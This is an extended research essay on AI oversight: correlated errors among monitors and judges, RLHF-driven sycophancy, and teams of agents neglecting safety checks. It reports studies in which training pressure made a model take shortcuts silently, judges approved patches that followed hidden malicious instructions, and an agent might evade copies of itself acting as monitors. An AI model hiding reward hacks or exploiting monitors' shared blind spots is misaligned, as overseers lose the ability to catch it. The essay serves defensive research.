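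Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to find false claims among those both models had accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, so the second model's activations seem to have added little new information.

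These experiments used short factual claims, which are much simpler than an agent's conduct. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI systems may become harder. In a personal comment on that work, Taylor judged that overseers in practice can usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, for example by reading a model's reasoning. Taylor also judged that they can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted, for example by examining the model's internals, but warned that current conditions may be unusually easy. These are one researcher's impressions, and they don't separate what each record contributes.

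### When training changes the record

Written reasoning helps a monitor only while it reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Google examined a small earlier run, which no production model came from, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, the words the model used when openly discussing reward hacks, or shortcuts to a high score, became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

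If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

The change also made it less reassuring to find no mention of a shortcut. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks and never mentions one it hasn't taken. At the start of training, a monitor that found no mention of a shortcut could estimate the chance of one at 0.1 × 0.112 / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9), or about 1.2%. By the end, the chance would be 3.9%, even if shortcuts were no more common. A monitor that still relied on the earlier figure would be overconfident that the model hadn't taken a shortcut, and adding more monitors that read the same reasoning would not correct this.

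In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from a single small run. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because the solutions still showed signs of them.

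## Human feedback and the AI labels that replace it

Many language model tasks have no answer key, so developers use people's opinions as the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

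Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1.1 points means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time.

### How much information a comparison carries

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and raters' mistakes reduce that. If both answers are equally likely to be better and the rater picks the better one 75% of the time, the choice carries

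1 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

about which answer is better. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons carry at most 19,000 bits, or about 2.4 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. So little information can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, probably because the model has already learned from its original training text what a polite or careful answer looks like. The labels mainly indicate which of these behaviours people want.

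A comparison carries less information when its result is easy to predict. If the developer is already 95% sure that the first answer is better, the same rater's choice carries only 0.04 bits, and if the developer is certain, it carries none. The developer therefore learns most per comparison from pairs where it is unsure which answer is better but raters can still tell.

Researchers often have no right answers to check raters against, so they report how often raters agree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists figures from three early RLHF projects. Raters agreed with one another on 68% of comparisons in one project and 72% in another, and they agreed with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of comparisons, both being right on 64% and both wrong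 on 4%. But raters with the same mistaken preference also agree, so these figures don't show how often raters are right.

### Reward as evidence

If training only maximised the score, the model would end up giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers prevent this by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and Korbak and colleagues show that the penalty turns training into a form of Bayesian updating. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

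(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the short proof that π* is the best possible result of training. Rewritten in terms of π*, the quantity that training maximises becomes

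β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The target has the form of Bayes' theorem. The original model is the prior, and e^(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for answer y. The formula for training a model on its own majority answers is a special case in which the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest.

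β determines how heavily the evidence counts. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 80%. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correcting one, so it predicts that raters prefer agreement 62% of the time.

| β | Weight of the evidence | Trained model agrees with the false belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
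| 1 | One rater who prefers agreement | 29% |
| 0.25 | Four independent raters who all prefer it | 65% |
| 0.1 | Ten independent raters who all prefer it | 97% |

The labels are the same in every row. With a β of 0.1, the developer makes the same mistake as an overseer who treats nine copies of a report as independent evidence. The Bayesian reading doesn't tell the developer which β to use, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such settings.

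Nobody consults the raters again after they label the data, so by the data processing inequality, the trained model cannot contain more information about what they wanted than the labels and the original models did. Training can still add computation, for instance by applying a method from one problem to another. But it reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that penalizing drift from the original model, compared with stopping training at the same distance from it, raised the reward model's score but did not improve true quality.

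### Mistakes that raters share

Taking a vote among more independent raters can remove random mistakes. But if nearly every rater prefers the worse answer on one comparison in ten, no number of raters will raise accuracy much above 90%.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI and 4.8 and 4.0 on the other two language tasks, well above the estimates for the nine AI judges on each task. But these estimates can't reveal a mistake that most people share, because the most common human label counts as the correct answer.

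Finding shared mistakes requires a separate measure of the truth, such as a thorough set of tests for a program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students with Python experience to judge whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the test results. If the verdicts had shared only their link to the truth, they would have correlated with one another at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, while the full sets had 34 on average, so they probably all approved programs that worked only in simple cases.

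On other tasks, raters hardly agree. Shin asked people to rate how well evidence supported a model's reasoning. In groups of ten and three raters, agreement was at most 0.018, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These groups are very small, but if the result holds more widely, such ratings would carry little information about the reasoning, however many the developer collected.

### Flattery

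Flattery is the shared error that researchers have studied most. They call a model sycophantic if it endorses what a user believes when it should correct them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

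*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation. Participants rated neutral or affirming responses above both critical responses and the two most sycophantic levels. Raters may therefore penalise obvious flattery but still reward a milder form that they don't recognise.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the problem worse. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. Then

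change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Training increases agreement whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. A model that almost always corrects the user changes little, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. Since m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make m₁ larger than m₀ when β is small, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The result assumes a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences from unlimited data, so collecting more labels from similar raters would not help.

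Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. RLHF can therefore reduce flattery where raters reward correction.

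Raters have a weak preference for agreement overall, and it depends on who the rater is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three collections of human comparisons and used an AI grader to measure how much each answer validated the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share where it was less validating.

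| Collection | Raters | Gap, all pairs | Gap, user makes an invalid moral claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that people train models to flatter them, but it doesn't conflict with the amplification result, since even a small preference can have a large effect if training gives it heavy weight. The large gap for moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, but the comparison doesn't test it because the three collections also differ in their prompts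 and instructions.

The same researchers derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, a fixed penalty subtracted from the score of each answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with a 20% agreement rate, a 0.5-point penalty would keep the rate at 20%. But someone has to identify the false beliefs first, so the correction depends on information that the raters' choices did not supply.

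### Persuasive answers

Raters can also reward an answer because it is well argued. In the main experiments by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to judge answers about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF increased their approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On the story questions, RLHF with a reward model trained for that task raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

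Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the setup caused much of this effect. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score arguments only by how convincing they sounded. The language model was given so little of the story that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither had the information needed to reward or produce correct answers, so persuasion was the main thing left to learn.

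The critics repeated one of the three experiments with the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. The misleading behaviour disappeared with the newer model even when the stories were shortened, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. The critics did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, for which about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off.

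The original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is true of some oversight, since people often judge work without seeing everything relevant to it. But the original figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The repeated experiment suggests that giving the reward model the relevant facts can matter more than collecting more opinions.

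### What an AI label can add

AI labels cost much less than human ones, so developers often have a model compare or grade the answers instead. The AI labeller was trained on human text and usually on human feedback, so its labels may largely repeat what the developer already had. Any gain has to come from its instructions, its knowledge, what it can look up or run, or how much work it does on each answer.

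Written principles are new data because they describe what the developer wants. The labeller applies them to every answer, so any mistake in them affects every label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. That effect is modest given that the values were chosen as likely to encourage flattery, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

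A labeller's knowledge helps if it includes things that the raters or the trained model do not know. Its mistakes become a serious problem when it judges a model better than itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 6 more, and model B gets the same 84 right plus 11 more. The judge marks only the extra correct answers as wrong, so A scores 94 and B, the better model, scores 89.

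Tools can give new facts to a labeller, as they do to a critic. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes a judge that reads an answer and some supplied context from one that runs explicit checks to reach its verdict. An AI labeller could run dozens of tests in the time a person takes to write two, but if it chose only simple tests, it would repeat the mistake of the students who judged programs.

Extra computation, such as repeated sampling, can average out a labeller's random errors. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness. A consistent preference, such as for long answers, needs a separate correction. In the paper's tests, correcting for length helped where length was unrelated to quality, but it worsened the selection of the best summaries in another test because people also gave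 longer summaries higher scores. A developer needs human labels to tell which case applies.

### How many human labels an AI judge can replace

Developers also use AI judges to measure how often a finished model's answers are right or safe. The standard method is to take the judge's average score on a large set of answers and correct it by the average difference between experts' scores and the judge's on a small set that both have labelled. The corrected score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, even if the judge tends to score too high or too low.

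The number of expert labels an AI judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that n expert labels combined with unlimited AI verdicts are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. They also show that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is judging is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels.

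Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones in every 100, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. Even if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, its 10 mistakes must be rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The table compares four judges that all agree with the experts on 90% of answers.

| What the judge rejects, per 100 answers | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
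| --- | --- |
| All 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 556 |
| 9 wrong answers and 9 right ones | 610 |
| 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 802 |
| Nothing | 1,000 |

The saving varies from 44% to zero, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that a judge is useful.

The theorem applies to unbiased estimates of a model's average score, made from randomly sampled answers marked pass or fail. It doesn't limit the value of AI labels for training. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method. The limit on how many labels a judge can save rises when judging is easier than doing the task, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of them. In experiments with pass-or-fail scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of chatbot answers, the saving exceeded half only when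 leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

The same limit applies to crowdworkers whose labels are less reliable than experts'. If their majority vote is right less often than the model, hiring more of them cannot reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

### A few human labels and many AI ones

Two methods published in 2026 model the judge's mistakes explicitly. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They use the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good answers (its false positive rate, FPR). A model exactly at the limit should then be flagged at a rate of

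FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit.

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than that, with a margin for uncertainty about the judge.

The table applies their formula to a failure-rate limit of 25%, with 100 human labels (25 of them failures), 10,000 AI labels, and the risk of passing a model at the limit held to 5%. The last column shows the true failure rate at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A higher figure is better because the test then passes more of the models that are below the limit.

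| Labels used | Even chance of passing at a failure rate of |
| --- | --- |
| 100 human labels only | 17.9% |
| With a judge that flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers | 17.2% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 5% of good answers | 20.3% |
| With the 80% judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 24.0% |

Adding the weaker judge makes the test slightly worse than using the human labels alone. About 98% of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates on 100 examples, so another 10,000 AI labels would barely help. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge improves the test. They also find that methods that treat the judge as a black box often detect safe models more reliably, though these methods provide less information about the judge's errors.

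*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using human labels to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. The result can be slightly biased, so the theorem by Dorner and colleagues doesn't cover it, but it varies less from sample to sample. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when the researchers also sorted answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but the method still needs those labels to set the range.

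### Raters who see the AI's verdict first

All of these methods assume that the human labels are independent of the AI judge's. That assumption fails if raters read the AI's verdict before giving their own. Shin points to a 1992 model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, in which people who see others' earlier decisions rationally ignore their own information.

Suppose an AI adviser is right 85% of the time and each rater, working alone, is right 75% of the time. A rater who disagrees with the adviser should still follow it, because the adviser is more likely to be right. Doing so raises the accuracy of each label from 75% to 85%. But eleven raters who follow the adviser all give the same answer, so their majority is also right only 85% of the time, while the majority of eleven independent raters would be right 97% of the time. Agreement between any two raters also rises from 62.5% to 100%,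 so a developer who used agreement to measure quality would conclude that the advice had helped.

To help raters use an AI's advice without simply copying it, developers can record each rater's own judgment before showing the advice. They can also have the AI point to a specific fault that the rater can check, instead of giving only a verdict.

Copied labels are most dangerous when the developer uses them to calibrate the judge. Suppose a judge catches only half of all failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the raters saw its verdicts first and followed them, the judge would appear to make no mistakes during calibration. It would flag only 23% of the answers from a model that fails 40% of the time. With 10,000 AI labels, that model would almost certainly pass a test meant to reject any model that fails at least 25% of the time.

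## What is lost when overseers share training and context

Raters who copy an AI judge's verdicts make the judge look better than it is, because their ratings are no longer a separate check on it. AI systems can also lose their independence without copying, for example by learning from the same text or reading the same transcript. The last column of the table assumes that every AI system in a protocol, including any judge, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and reads the same text.

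| Protocol | Source of gain | Condition it needs | What remains with the same weights and text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling with a vote | Averaging out noise | The model's most frequent answer is right | All of it |
| Group discussion | One agent's work corrects another's | Agents can recognise better reasoning | Corrections of occasional slips |
| Judged debate | Facts and faults an opponent brings out | The judge can check the decisive point | Faults found by extra work |
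| Critique | Faults the judge had missed | The judge can check each objection | Faults found on a second look |
| Panels of judges and monitors | Different errors cancel; records combine | Members miss different things | Averaging out noise |
| Human feedback | People's knowledge of what they want | Raters see the relevant facts and judge separately | With AI labels instead: written principles and extra work |

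When overseers share training and context, most protocols in the table still add new computation, but they no longer add private knowledge or protect against mistakes the model makes consistently. Repeated sampling loses nothing because its samples already share the same training and context. Panels lose the most because their usual purpose is to gather different opinions.

### Four things that agents can share

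Agents can share weights, text, training data and incentives. When a coding agent reviews its own work in the same conversation, the reviewer and the author share all four. To learn which of these matters, an overseer needs experiments that change one at a time.

The clearest evidence on shared weights comes from questions that ask for a rough quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models with publicly available weights. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of +2. Across the questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Sharing weights therefore makes errors much more alike, but most of the correlation remains without it.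 Similar training text or features of the questions themselves could explain some of the correlation between different models.

Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the model had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error they shared. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of one model, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

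The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate because developers rarely publish their data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested small classifiers that make predictions about people. Models for different tasks generally failed the same people more often when they learned from the same examples than when each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar check on their activation probes. Training two probes on separate halves of the data lowered their error correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe and made no clear difference for the other. Pairs of probes still accepted the same false claims about as often. Both experiments compare identical examples with very similar ones, so they probably understate the effect of training large models on much the same internet text.

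The effect of shared context is easier to study, since a researcher can keep the model fixed and change what it reads. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models rate their own actions, either in the conversation where they had taken them or in a fresh one. In a fresh conversation, the chance that a working software patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 99%. It fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when they rated it in the original conversation rather than a fresh one.

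Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch hardly changed its rating. In the coding tests, the bias also mostly disappeared when the patch came from another model, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could miss the problem entirely. But a fresh conversation seems to help more with rating an action than with finding faults. In Song's experiment, a fresh reviewer found about as many planted errors as one in the original conversation. A third kind of reviewer, who started fresh but also saw the author's original instructions, had an F1 score of 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for a reviewer who saw only the work. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

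An author's reasoning can influence a reviewer more than the reviewer's instructions do. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning behind the answers. The table gives results for 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which was right 23.2% of the time. Percentages are calculated separately for wrong and right answers.

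| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: without → with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The two small judges mostly adopted the author's mistakes. The reasoning helped the stronger judges find errors, but also made them reject many more right answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes much better arguments than Qwen3-8B, all the judges accepted more wrong answers. As with human raters, an overseer can have the reviewer record its own verdict before reading the reasoning.

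The best evidence on incentives comes from human auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some measurements unannounced. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

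False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. For AI oversight, the closest parallel is a reviewer that a developer trains with the same reward as the model whose work it reviews, such as a reward given whenever a task is marked as finished.

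Nobody has run an equally clean test with AI judges. In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues added one sentence to a judge's instructions about how its scores would affect the model it was judging. Without that sentence, one judge flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe. When told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users, it flagged 23.3%, and its written reasoning never mentioned the release. Threats to retrain or shut down the model also tended to make judges more lenient. But the judge had nothing to gain or lose, and a wide release should have been a reason for more caution, so the judge may have been reacting to high-stakes wording more than to an incentive.

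### Multiplying miss rates

Developers often defend a system by counting its layers of protection. If two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For two monitors with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the formula is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of attempts. The second monitor then catches 54% of what the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same quantity for their probes and found that a second probe exposed about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

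Nuclear and aviation engineers have long dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure. A power station may have several backup generators, but one flood can disable them all. In 1989, an engine broke apart in the tail of United Airlines Flight 232, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, any one of which could have kept the aircraft controllable. Engineers therefore don't simply multiply the failure rates of redundant components. In the beta-factor model, a standard method, they divide each component's failures into those whose cause affects only that component and those whose cause disables every copy at once.

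The same split works for monitors. Suppose a shared blind spot hides 4.26% of sabotage attempts from every monitor, and each monitor independently misses 6% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and any two have a correlation of 0.4. The chance that k monitors all miss an attempt is

0.0426 + 0.9574 × 0.06ᵏ.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
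| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.60% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.28% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.26% |

A developer who multiplies four miss rates will report that 1 attempt in 10,000 gets through, when the true figure is about 1 in 23. The third and fourth monitors contribute almost nothing. If the blind spot were half as large, two monitors together would miss about 2.5% of attempts, which is better than any number of monitors could achieve with the original blind spot. Other patterns of shared misses can produce the same correlation, so a developer has to measure how often all the monitors fail together.

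Kim and colleagues simulated hiring, and their results show how multiplying probabilities can mislead when judgments aren't independent. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so some of the agreement between models was correct. But assuming independence still underestimated the share of applicants with no interviews by a factor of more than 60.

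Improving each monitor can help more than making the monitors different from each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that, for one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families. For two monitors that each have a 10% miss rate, that drop would reduce the joint miss rate only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each monitor's miss rate, with the correlation held at 0.4, would reduce the joint rate from 4.6% to 2.2%.

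The engineering analogy is too optimistic because an agent trying to avoid detection might choose actions that its monitors tend to miss, whereas a flood isn't timed for the day when the generators are most exposed. If the monitors are copies of the agent, it may be able to predict what they will miss by considering which actions it would flag as a monitor. If it always succeeded, all four monitors would miss every attempt, however well they had done on a random sample of test cases.

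### What silence is worth

An overseer usually sees only that no monitor has raised an alarm. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks involve sabotage, and that each monitor misses 10% of sabotage and never flags honest work. If one monitor raises no alarm, the chance of sabotage falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 1.1%. If four independent monitors raise no alarm, the chance is about 1 in 90,000. If the four have the shared blind spot, it is 0.47%, or 1 in 210, and a hundred such monitors would leave it practically the same. The overseer can therefore take reassurance from the first monitor, but the others add little if they share its blind spot.

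Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found strongly correlated errors even among leading models from three companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons between two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but a panel of both kinds was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

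The researchers also had ten smaller judges compare two sets of answers. In up to 28% of their samples, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between the sets when a test that counted each comparison once did not. A developer who treated the votes as independent could announce that a new model is safer than the old one on evidence that doesn't support it.

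Agreement can still be reliable on some tasks. When Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 100 product labels on which all 21 of their judges had agreed, the expert overturned none. Given that result, the true error rate is unlikely to be much above 3%. The judges' errors were correlated in that study too, so the researchers needed the expert's audit to learn how far to trust a unanimous verdict.

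### When each agent leaves the checking to others

Agents can also fail together because none of them checks for the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, using the same programming tasks. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two.

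The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 for the other two. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Agents tended to keep to their assigned part even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

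Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the model that labelled these behaviours from the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. The agents also had to trade safety against cost, so some of the gap may come from teams and single agents balancing the two differently.

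Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. The document alone added 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they didn't test more.

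The pattern was weaker in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without promoting misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents, and Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap. Checking behaviour consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. All the models were Claude models, so other developers' models may behave differently.

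This loss is separate from the one caused by shared knowledge, because the same model would have done the check if it had been working alone. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of problems when it looks, but looks only half the time. It then misses 55% of problems overall. Two such monitors, even if independent, will both miss 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of problems, three times as many as one monitor that always looks. Replacing one of them with another company's model would not fix this, but making one responsible for looking might. But a safety lead with the same blind spot as everyone else will still miss the same problems, even when looking carefully.

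### What shared training is good for

The most practical advantage of using copies of one model is predictability. A developer who has measured one model's mistakes can apply the results to every copy used in the same way. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, single answers to each question predicted the average error of thirty-agent teams almost exactly. With a mixture of models, the developer has to measure how each combination behaves.

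A copy may also understand the author's approach better than an unfamiliar reviewer would. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as writers and reviewers on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite the program but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
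| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own programs and broke 6, so a reviewer with the same weights as the author added a lot. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13, though Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs did help. Models may understand their own programs better, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, which explains the results just as well. The study did not compare review with spending the same effort on a longer first attempt.

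The third advantage is that a copy can give the overseer new information, for example by pointing out a bug that a person could not find. This works for mistakes that the author could have caught with more effort. A copy helps much less when the developer suspects that the model is deliberately hiding something, because the copy may have the same reason to hide it.

### An audit for a proposed protocol

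Suppose a company's AI agent rewrites the code that issues refunds. Three copies of the same model read the new code and the agent's explanation, discuss them, and vote unanimously to approve the change. An engineer sees the vote and accepts the change. The company could ask six questions before relying on this procedure.

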